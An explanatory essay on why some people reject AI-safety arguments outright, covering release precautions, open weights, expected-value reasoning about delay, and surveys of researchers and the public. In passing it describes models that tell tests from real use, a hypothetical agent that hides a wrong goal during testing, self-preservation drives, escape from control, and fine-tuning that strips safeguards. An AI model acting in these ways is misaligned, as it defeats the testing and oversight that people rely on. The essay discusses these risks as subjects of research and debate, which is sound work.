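# Why some communities reject AI-safety arguments outright, and how this affects debate about release precautions

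## What do AI-safety arguments ask developers to do before release?

AI safety is the field that studies how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause large-scale harm, through misuse or loss of human control, and how to prevent it. Much of its practical advice concerns the release of new models. Before release, a developer can test a model, hold it back, limit who uses it or drop it altogether, but some of these options are no longer available afterwards. Release precautions are steps of this kind that come before a full release or replace it. Companies, governments and researchers have argued over them since at least 2019. Many people who oppose a given precaution have looked at the model and think the danger is small or the precaution's drawbacks are too great. Others reject AI-safety arguments outright, which means they dismiss the whole class because of who makes the arguments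 or what kind of arguments they are, without examining the particular case.

AI safety is a young field. Its share of accepted papers at ten AI conferences rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, according to *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which sorted 69,290 papers with the help of a language model. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field's early arguments to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. They were concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or beats people across nearly all intellectual work (definitions vary), and with systems beyond it. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, took up the cause and became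 a major source of the field's funding and staff. Many disputes over release, however, concern harms well short of extinction.

### What the arguments claim

Misuse is the easiest danger to explain. A model that writes working code can write malicious code for a criminal, and a model that explains laboratory methods can explain them to someone who wants a weapon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped prepare, describes a competition in which an AI agent (a system that acts with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It also reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Finding software flaws is as useful for repairing them as for exploiting them, and the report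 leaves open whether defenders or attackers gain more.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. Developers train AI models on examples and feedback, and cannot fully predict what the models will learn. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. This is harmless in a game, but people who make the loss-of-control argument worry about a far more capable system that has learned the wrong goal, can run code and spend money, and behaves well during testing. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for such an outcome but were improving in relevant ones. They added that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes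 the tests less reliable.

Finally, the claim that some harms are irreversible bears most directly on timing. Engineers usually make a technology safe by putting it into use, watching for accidents and fixing what went wrong, which works as long as the accidents are small enough to learn from. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) treats this as an economic problem. People can learn about a technology by using it on a larger scale, which risks irreversibly scaling up something dangerous, or by waiting, which delays its gains. Restraint now keeps open the option of stopping later. Governments face the same difficulty, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

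AI ethics is a separate field, though it shares some of these concerns. It studies harms AI does now, such as bias, surveillance and exploitation, and who is responsible for them. If a health algorithm refers too few Black patients for care, an ethics researcher asks whose interests the system serves, which past inequality it repeats and who is liable. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers often trace it to the social system around the machine.

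Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that it should include any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, and they show that people in the field often talk as if only catastrophes from future systems counted. Most release disputes concern this narrower set of risks. Silva points out that leading developers' frameworks for deciding when to hold back a model converge on weapons, hacking and loss of control, and that most don't treat racial or other discrimination as a reason to do so.

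### The precautions, from lightest to heaviest

1. Testing. The developer measures dangerous capabilities and brings in a red team, a group that attacks the model to find its weak points. The release date stands unless the results are bad.
2. Delay. The developer moves the date, to finish the tests or to repair what they turned up.
3. Staged release. The developer publishes smaller or weaker versions first and watches for harm before publishing the rest, as OpenAI did with its text generator GPT-2 in 2019.
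4. Restricted access. The developer lets only chosen users work with the model. Mozilla found and repaired 271 flaws in its Firefox browser with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before that model's public release, according to Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*.
5. Cancellation. OpenAI reportedly scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, as Kanchwala (2026), in *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*, relates.

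The order is rough, since two weeks of restricted access may cost a company less than a year of delay would, and developers combine the steps. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes one combination. The developer first runs the model on its own servers for trusted partners or the public, looks for harmful features, and perhaps trains the model further. It then publishes the model for download only if it is confident that the risk is minimal.

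Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access, from models nobody outside the company can use to models whose every component is public. Public argument tends to reduce these to a choice between open and closed models, which *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls a false dichotomy. Who gets access first also matters. Landolt and colleagues model a contest over software flaws in which an attacker needs only a working exploit, whereas the defender must find the flaw, write, test and ship a repair, and wait for users to install it. Defenders keep this disadvantage if both sides get a stronger model on the same day. Releasing it to defenders first gives them a head start, but the developer has to delay the wider release.

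### Why nobody can call back published weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that it uses to turn a request into an answer. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's computers, and users send their requests there. The developer can then watch for abuse, close accounts, fix the model for everyone at once, or switch it off.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machine. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Websites that distribute models can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep them or post them elsewhere.

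Users can also remove an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen examples) until it no longer refuses harmful requests. They can then share the altered version, so others can use it without repeating the work. Tse and colleagues add that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards even when the user has no bad intent. The original developer does not see these changes, and its later fixes reach only those who choose to install them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of such models as an international concern because the risks cross borders along with the files.

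Open release can still be the right choice, and Tse and colleagues list many benefits: outsiders can inspect the model, hospitals or firms can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt the model to their needs. They conclude that developers should set the warning levels lower before an open release, because little can be done afterwards. Five of the framework's contributors work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, but the other three work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models and so has a commercial reason to prefer looser limits.

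Hosted access also has weaknesses. Switching a model off prevents further use but does not undo damage already done. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists ways around a restriction: stealing the weights, training a copy on the hosted model's answers, buying access through intermediaries, or using a comparable foreign model. A release's marginal risk, a central term in the dispute over open models, is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it.

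### Delay as a calculation

The case for taking time over a release does not depend on believing that disaster is likely. Delay pays when

(chance of harm) × (share of harm that testing would prevent) × (size of harm) > cost of delay.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, that further testing would prevent half of that harm, and that the delay would cost $50 million. The expected benefit of testing is 0.02 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $100 million. This is twice the cost of the delay, so the developer should wait even though the model is 98% likely to do no harm. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is above 1%, which is $50 million divided by $5 billion.

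Changing any of these terms can change the answer. If testing would prevent only a tenth of the harm, its benefit falls to $20 million, the break-even chance rises to 5%, and the developer should release at once. For testing to prevent harm, the test must detect the problem, the company must act on the result, and the repair must work. If each of these has an 80% chance, testing prevents about half of the harm.

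Gan (2026) argues in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that slowing AI development as a whole helps only if safety research uses the extra time to make AI safer, and that nobody has measured how well it does so. In Gan's scenario, which uses numbers based on a forecasting group's judgments, a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety research would need at least 17 months to bring the monthly danger below a chosen ceiling. If the research were half as productive, the laboratory would need about 34 months, more than the 30 the scenario allows for development.

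The downsides of delay deserve the same care. They include lost revenue, the lead a rival may gain, and whatever good the model would have done for people during the wait.

A single "chance of harm" also hides differences in how soon people could replace a withheld model. Commey separates well-equipped attackers, who will find a substitute, from scattered defenders, who may take longer. At his illustrative rates, a well-equipped attacker has a 61% chance of having a substitute after one year and a defender has a 50% chance, so withholding the model hurts defenders somewhat more. The restriction does work against opportunists who have no other route to the capability. Commey does not conclude that release is better. The result depends on how many people fall into each group, what they do with the model and how much weight irreversible loss should carry.

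### Disagreement, discounting and rejection

People can refuse a precaution for different reasons, which the invented case helps to distinguish. An engineer who has studied the model may put the chance of harm at 0.5%. The expected benefit of delay is then $25 million, half its cost, so she favours release. She disagrees about the numbers, so a bad test result could change her mind by pushing her estimate above 1%.

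Another listener has no estimate of his own, but he notices that the 2% comes from the developer, which may want its product to sound powerful. He halves the figure, at which point the delay just breaks even. If he quartered it, the delay would no longer be worthwhile. Discounting a source in this way is ordinary prudence, and it applies equally to a company's assurance that its model is safe or a warning from an organisation that raises money on warnings. If he is really discounting the source, he will reduce the discount when someone without the same interest finds the same thing.

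People who reject AI-safety arguments outright reason as if the chance of harm were zero, though few would say so. Zero times any harm is zero, so no test is worth a day's delay, however easy the test or large the possible loss, and no finding about the particular model can matter. Safety advocates can make the opposite mistake by treating the possible loss as infinite. Any chance above zero then justifies any delay, and evidence about the model again makes no difference.

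In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy, a committed advocate of AI safety, defines denial as dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. He allows that doubt about future superintelligent systems can reasonably be called scepticism. The problem is that this definition judges people largely by their conclusion. Someone who has read the arguments closely and finds them weak has not refused to consider them. Yampolskiy also sorts sceptics by who they are, with categories that include "non-experts" and "wrong experts". This may be a fair reason to give their views less weight, but using it to skip their arguments would be the same fault he complains of. He does, however, go on to answer objections one by one.

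People reject AI-safety arguments outright for different reasons. Some think AI is too weak to be dangerous; Yampolskiy's catalogue of objections includes the claims that AI does not exist and that superintelligence is impossible. Others, including many accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, expect AI to be so beneficial that they see caution as the real harm. A third group thinks the industry is dishonest and treats every warning as advertising or as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry bends rules or regulators to its own advantage. Even if this suspicion is sound, it does not show that the risk is zero, because disregarding an unreliable source leaves a person with the same estimate they had before hearing it.

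Evidence that addresses the objections of one of these groups can strengthen those of another. A company's report that its model broke into a test network is evidence against the view that AI is weak, but people who already believe the company exaggerates to increase sales see the report as more advertising.

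## How many people reject these arguments outright?

No survey has measured this directly. Surveys record how large people think the risks of AI are, but people who call the risks small may or may not have read the arguments. Depending on the question, between 1% and 17% of AI researchers surveyed gave the answer closest to outright rejection. A much larger share, 43% in one survey, thinks catastrophic risks are overstated, but at least almost half of those people also think researchers should be concerned about them.

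### Why it is hard to measure

Yampolskiy sorts the objections to AI risk into six groups. Some concern priorities (superintelligence is too far off, other problems matter more) and some are technical (AI is just a tool, people can always turn it off). Others concern safety research itself (nobody can do it usefully today) or ethics (smarter beings deserve to win). He calls the fifth group "biased" and the sixth miscellaneous. Most of these objections are claims about the world, which a person could reach by careful thought and give up on new evidence. A few are about the people involved, such as the claims that AI safety researchers do not write code or that most AI researchers are not worried, and someone who relies only on these never has to look at a particular model.

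The wording of an objection rarely shows how a person came to hold it. An engineer who has followed the field for 20 years may conclude that "AGI is too far away", while someone else may say the same thing as an excuse for not reading about it. Both people will tick the same box on a questionnaire.

A pollster could distinguish people who reject AI-safety arguments outright from people who merely distrust the developer by describing a specific test result, such as a finding that a model helps novices make a pathogen, and asking whether it would change their view of the release. The pollster could randomly vary whether the result is attributed to the developer, a government laboratory or a university critic of the industry. People who merely distrust the developer would be swayed more by the laboratory or the critic, while people who reject the arguments outright would not be swayed by any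 of the three. The surveys described below did not do this, so their figures can only suggest limits on how many people reject the arguments outright.

### A survey built from the objections

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closest to asking about the objections themselves. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field used the language model Claude to extract objections and counterarguments from 42 interviews with AI experts, then turned the most common ones into nine statements, grouped with the help of Yampolskiy's categories. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. The survey defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

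The table gives seven of the nine statements. The averages run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
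| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

These two groups overlap. The 43% who think the risks are overstated and the 77% who think researchers should be concerned add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a person may think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want engineers to work on it. At most 23% can have called the risks overstated without agreeing that researchers should be concerned, and some of those will have been neutral on the second point.

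Only 17% agreed that safety work often wastes time. People in industry agreed least on average, though the sample included only about 14 of them.

Field finds that beliefs about AI tend to cluster into two views. In the "controllable tool" view, future AIs will have no goals of their own, people can switch them off, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AIs will develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control, and researchers ought to worry. Preferences about when AGI should arrive fit the same pattern. Respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the statement that people can always turn AIs off, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

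Field identified the two views by calculating the correlation between each pair of answers and linking the pairs above a threshold. This method groups beliefs but does not show how many people hold each set. Respondents from industry, for instance, leaned towards agreeing both that AIs will be tools without goals and that self-preservation drives will emerge.

The tool view is also compatible with many AI-safety concerns. If AI is only a tool, there is much less reason to fear that it will escape control, but criminals could still use it to do harm. A person who holds this view consistently therefore still has a reason to test a new model for hacking ability before release.

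### Are the unconcerned simply uninformed?

Many of Field's respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. Asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Another 58% said the same of "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. (The paper's abstract puts the share who had heard of instrumental convergence at 21%, but this is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

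Respondents who knew AI-safety terms were less likely to view AI as just a tool. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Twenty-nine percent of those familiar with instrumental convergence expected AIs to remain tools, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

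The evidence for this is thin. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is none. Familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers (−0.23 squared).

Even that correlation may come largely from a few people. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in a single Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey. Their published averages are all whole numbers divided by seven, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Seven people who know the vocabulary and firmly deny that the risks are overstated could produce much of such a weak correlation. Recalculating it without them would be a simple check.

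Cause and effect could also run the other way. People who start to worry about AI will probably read about it and learn the terms, while those who find the worry silly have little reason to. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. In this case, 51% of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although most had little or no familiarity with the term for the argument behind this.

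Field's data could also be used against the safety researchers, who knew less than their colleagues about some standard machine-learning concepts, such as Markov random fields, a kind of statistical model. A sceptic could say that people worry about AI because they don't know enough engineering. If unfamiliarity is a reason to discount one group's opinion, it is also a reason to discount the other's.

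Field's survey included an experiment, which can separate cause from effect. Each respondent rated the nine statements, read a short text assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. The texts were an excerpt by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, on the difficulty of giving machines the right goals; a warning by the technologist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies; a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; and, for comparison, a *Wired* article about AI misuse that did not mention AGI or extinction.

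Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Field takes the weak response as a sign of settled worldviews, which is possible, but only 87 of the 111 respondents continued past the reading. That leaves about 22 for each text, and a modest effect could easily go undetected in groups that small. A few pages may also be too little to make up for years of not reading the literature. The result neither confirms nor rules out that ignorance causes scepticism.

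The few written comments are more useful for understanding outright rejection. One reader responded to the argument itself, objecting that a trend on a graph need not continue and that Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, must stop somewhere. Another complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". The word "usual" suggests that this reader had placed the text in a familiar category and judged that category instead of the argument.

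### What larger surveys of researchers found

The longest-running survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that studies the future of AI. Since 2016, it has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. Grace and colleagues ran the latest published round in 2024 and posted the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, an essay defending people who warn about AI risks, Alexander (2026) reports that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and that 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

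Respondents who think the whole subject worthless must be fewer than the 28% who did not ask for more safety research, because that 28% also includes everyone content with the present amount. Yampolskiy's catalogue includes the objection that most AI researchers are not worried, which these figures show to be false, at least for those who answered.

People can also be optimistic about AI without rejecting these arguments. In the 2023 survey round, which Grace and colleagues published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

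Critics object to the way AI Impacts words its survey questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, was among about 20,000 people invited to an earlier round. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took a "doomer" perspective and some required him to assume that AI able to outdo people at every task would eventually exist. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the survey used four differently worded questions about extinction or a similar outcome, and that the median answer in 2023 was 5% on three of them and 10% on the fourth. This is good evidence that the exact wording made little difference to those who answered. But it doesn't account for people who, like Dietterich, declined because they disliked the premise, and sceptics are probably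 over-represented among them.

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers and asked them an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They received 4,260 usable answers, which they sorted by hand and reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was the main worry of 3.4%.

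O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3.4% figure as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks. It does show that few researchers consider extinction their greatest worry. But someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction over the long run may still worry more about fake news this year, so the figure is compatible with Grace's finding that more than half see at least a 10% chance.

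The figure also leaves out much of what AI safety covers. Another 4.0% named alignment and control (whether AI does what people intend and stays under their authority), and malicious use is one of the field's main subjects. But some people who named malicious use rejected other parts of the field. One wrote that they did not fear a superintelligent AI going rogue, only what people would do with much stupider systems.

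Researchers' views on AGI may be the best predictor of such differences. In the same survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry and 2% named hype. Among those who did not, 1% named existential risk or alignment and 10% named hype. Someone who doubts that AGI will arrive can reasonably worry little about its consequences, but it is unknown how carefully these people had examined the question.

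Both of these large surveys date from 2024, before much of the recent progress in AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced models, which is a stronger position than wanting more safety research.

### What the public thinks

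The American public does not seem to reject warnings about AI in large numbers. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, while only about half said the same about promoting technological innovation. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that concern about the pace crosses party lines.

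Poll results depend on the question asked. Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026) compared five differently worded national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans in every poll that gave results by party. In September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on another poll, in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

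None of this shows that the public has weighed AI-safety arguments and accepted them. Many people who want AI to slow down are thinking of their jobs. Ortutay and Sanders quote a truck driver in Minnesota who imagines self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night, and they report about as much demand for protecting workers as for human control. People can also accept a warning with as little thought as others give to dismissing it, and the polls do not measure this.

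The public appears to be more wary of AI than the experts. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 official UK survey, in which 28% of people thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Only 9% of the researchers they surveyed thought so. The size of the gap is approximate because the researchers came from 92 countries and the public sample came only from the UK.

### The answers that come closest

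In the London survey, 1.4% of researchers said that nothing worried them about AI, and one explained that it was "just a software". This answer comes closest to an estimate of zero risk, but the figure leaves out an important group who also reject the arguments. A researcher who regards every warning about catastrophe as advertising may worry a great deal about biased algorithms or the power of technology companies, and will name one of those instead. The 5.1% who worried most about hype probably include some of these people, along with others who just dislike exaggeration.

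Field's statement that safety work often slows progress and wastes time is broader, because it covers safety work on any model, and 17% agreed with it. But "often" allows for exceptions, and an engineer who has sat through several useless safety reviews might agree from experience.

Among the public, the 8% who say AI is developing too slowly are the closest match to accelerationists. They may still accept precautions for a particular model, just as someone who wants new medicines sooner may want them tested in trials first.

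Low response rates add to the uncertainty. Field's 17% represents about 19 people, and another 979 did not reply. The true share among everyone invited could range from about 2%, if none of those 979 agreed with the statement, to 92%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone does not show where the true share lies between them. Field thinks people already interested in AI safety were more likely to answer, in which case 17% is too low. The London survey has a much larger sample but the same problem, because about 4% of those invited gave usable answers.

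A more extreme result came from a public event at Harvard University on AI's existential risk, where the organisers asked the audience a question adapted from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before the event was a 40–60% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with 5% among the researchers in the earlier survey. The same kind of self-selection probably explains much of this gap, since people who attend an event about a danger tend to believe in it already. Differences in the wording and date of the two surveys may also explain part of it.

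### Why a small group can look large

Online debate can make outright rejection look more common than it is, because a few people can write most of the posts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 researchers in a community of 1,000 reject AI safety outright and each post about it 20 times a month, while the other 950 each post once every two months. The 50 would write 1,000 posts a month and everyone else 475, so 5% of the people would write about two-thirds of the posts. A small group of people who are certain that AI will kill everyone could seem larger than it is for the same reason.

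Collections of hostile remarks show that contempt for the field exists in print, but they give very little evidence of how common it is. Yampolskiy, for example, fills most of a paragraph with insults aimed at people who worry about AI, among them "technopanic", "fearmongers" and "AI weenies". The insults come from 13 publications, and nine of the phrases share a single citation, to a web developer.

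Writers also tend to define a debate by its extremes. Field's paper opens with Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who puts it near zero. Most of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed are far from both. In an earlier report quoted by Tech Brew (2025), the London team complained that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out the wide range of views among researchers. They meant company leaders, evangelists for the technology and self-proclaimed experts.

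Some of those voices matter more to release decisions than any poll. Hendrix reports that in September 2026 President Donald Trump, asked about calls to slow AI development, told reporters that "negative forces" were raising the subject and should not be. He also said that the country could have guardrails, so he was not refusing every precaution. But his remark about negative forces was aimed at the people giving the warning, and he has far more power over AI policy than the 111 experts in Field's survey.

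## Why have many machine-learning researchers dismissed them?

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, and it produced nearly all the models in the release disputes. Its researchers know the technology well, so outsiders have good reason to take their doubts seriously. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), David Krueger recalls that as a newcomer he assumed his colleagues must have good reasons not to worry about extinction. After ten years in the field, he believed the main reasons were "cultural and historical". Krueger now argues against the sceptics, but their own statements support much of his account.

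### Promises that failed

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Similar promises followed, and funders lost patience more than once. Krueger writes that by 2012, after several such cycles, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and had turned to narrower tasks such as self-driving cars. He did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime either until that year, when deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks, began a run of successes.

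To someone who remembers decades of wrong forecasts about AI, a warning about superintelligence sounds like another one. That record is a good reason to discount new forecasts heavily, but a much weaker reason to ignore a warning about a finished model, because anyone with access can check whether the model writes working malware. The early forecasts also concerned programs built on quite different principles, so their failure is little evidence of what today's models will do.

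### Distrust of speculative argument

Machine-learning researchers usually settle disputes by experiment. They run a new method on a shared test and publish the score. The early AI-safety arguments included no such results, since they were based on general premises about goals and intelligence and concerned machines that nobody had built. Krueger adds that no safe experiment could definitively show whether an AI system would kill everyone, and that many researchers dismiss the concern for this reason.

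There are good grounds for distrusting long chains of reasoning. If an argument has ten independent steps, each 80% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%, although a reader who found each step persuasive may feel much surer than that. In a later catalogue of objections, Yampolskiy and Vemir Ambartsoumean record the sceptics' argument that the apocalypse depends on many conditions and would be prevented if any one of them failed. They reply that AI already does harm and will do more as it improves. This does not answer the objection, because present harms do not show that the steps towards extinction hold. A better reply is that disaster might come by several routes, and that an 11% chance of losing everything is very large.

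Sceptical researchers sometimes move from "nobody has shown this" to "this will not happen". Predicting that nothing unusual will occur feels cautious, but a bridge engineer is cautious in a different way, by designing for heavier lorries than she expects.

Another complaint is that safety work is useless before the dangerous system exists. The computer scientist Michael Littman, whom Yampolskiy and Ambartsoumean quote, compared it to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. That view was reasonable in 2015, when he said it. By 2026, developers had models that could run code and act on the internet, and they could measure what those models did. A researcher who distrusts speculation should welcome tests before release, because they replace some speculation with results. Such a researcher still has good reason to doubt detailed stories about the 2030s.

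### Warnings from outsiders

Bostrom is a philosopher, and Yudkowsky never held a university post. In the mid-2010s, the most famous people repeating their concerns were the businessman Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* contrasted them with Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford, built it at Google and become chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. Ng spoke for "those of us shipping AI technology" and saw no realistic path from that work to the disasters Musk and Hawking described.

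People who build AI systems know better than a physicist what those systems can do today. Their advantage is smaller in predicting how quickly the systems will improve or how governments and criminals will use them. Krueger thinks his colleagues were too quick to call outsiders ignorant, and says many of these colleagues did not know the arguments they were rejecting.

Some insiders worried from the start. Krueger notes that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, thought people should expect machines to take control. Insiders are now openly divided. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks.

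LeCun also objects to the people giving the warnings. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, and he called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded". On their own, these objections would amount to outright rejection, but he also makes a technical argument that does not depend on anyone's motives. Ng separates motives from arguments more carefully. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he lists incentives for spreading fear, including publicity, then says that motives are hard to guess and that people should argue about policies on their merits.

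### The case that AI is too weak to be dangerous

In March 2016, Andrew Ng told a conference that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Fortune, 2016). To explain the comparison, he wrote in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat* that AI was still very limited and that almost all its value came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the right answers, such as photographs with the names of the people in them. *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* quotes more of his Splinter interview, in which he said that evil AI might arrive in hundreds or thousands of years, but that he did not know how to work on it productively. He thought lost jobs were the real problem (Stanford GSB, 2017).

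Ng was making a claim about priorities. He told the 2016 conference that he did not object to committees studying the danger, though he did not want to sit on one. Yampolskiy and Ambartsoumean quote a good reply to his comparison with overcrowding on Mars, which is that companies are spending heavily on more capable AI and nobody is doing the same to overcrowd Mars. A closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

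LeCun's argument is more technical. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* summarises a 2024 interview in which he said they fall short of house cats, which have a mental model of the physical world, lasting memory, some reasoning and an ability to plan. When a departing OpenAI researcher called for urgent work on controlling systems much smarter than people, LeCun replied that we first need "the beginning of a hint of a design" for a system smarter than a cat.

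In the strongest version of the argument, a system would have to make long plans in unfamiliar situations, and predict the effects of actions that nobody had described to it, to escape from people who are trying to stop it. A system cannot learn to do this from text alone, however much it reads. A truly dangerous AI would therefore need a new design, and its engineers could build safeguards into that design. Restrictions on today's language models would slow down a useful product without making later systems any safer.

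*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun calls language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models", systems meant to predict how their surroundings will change. His company gains if investors share his view of language models, but he held that view before he founded the company, and others can test it without trusting him.

By October 2026, Yann LeCun had narrowed his argument. Park (박, 2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, reports that LeCun told an audience in Seoul that AI was not clever enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software development, it only reproduced what people already knew. He added that an all-powerful system cannot suddenly appear because AI improves gradually in many fields.

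### AI as "normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor reach a similarly calm conclusion without assuming that AI is weak. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies because both transformed society slowly and through people's decisions. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

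Their forecast divides progress into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns these into products, and adoption begins when people decide to use them. In slides that share the essay's title, Narayanan gives the example of AI code editors. Early users make simple apps for themselves with these editors, which may eventually lead to highly personalised software. Every stage takes time, so they expect that even a sudden improvement in the models would take decades to transform the economy.

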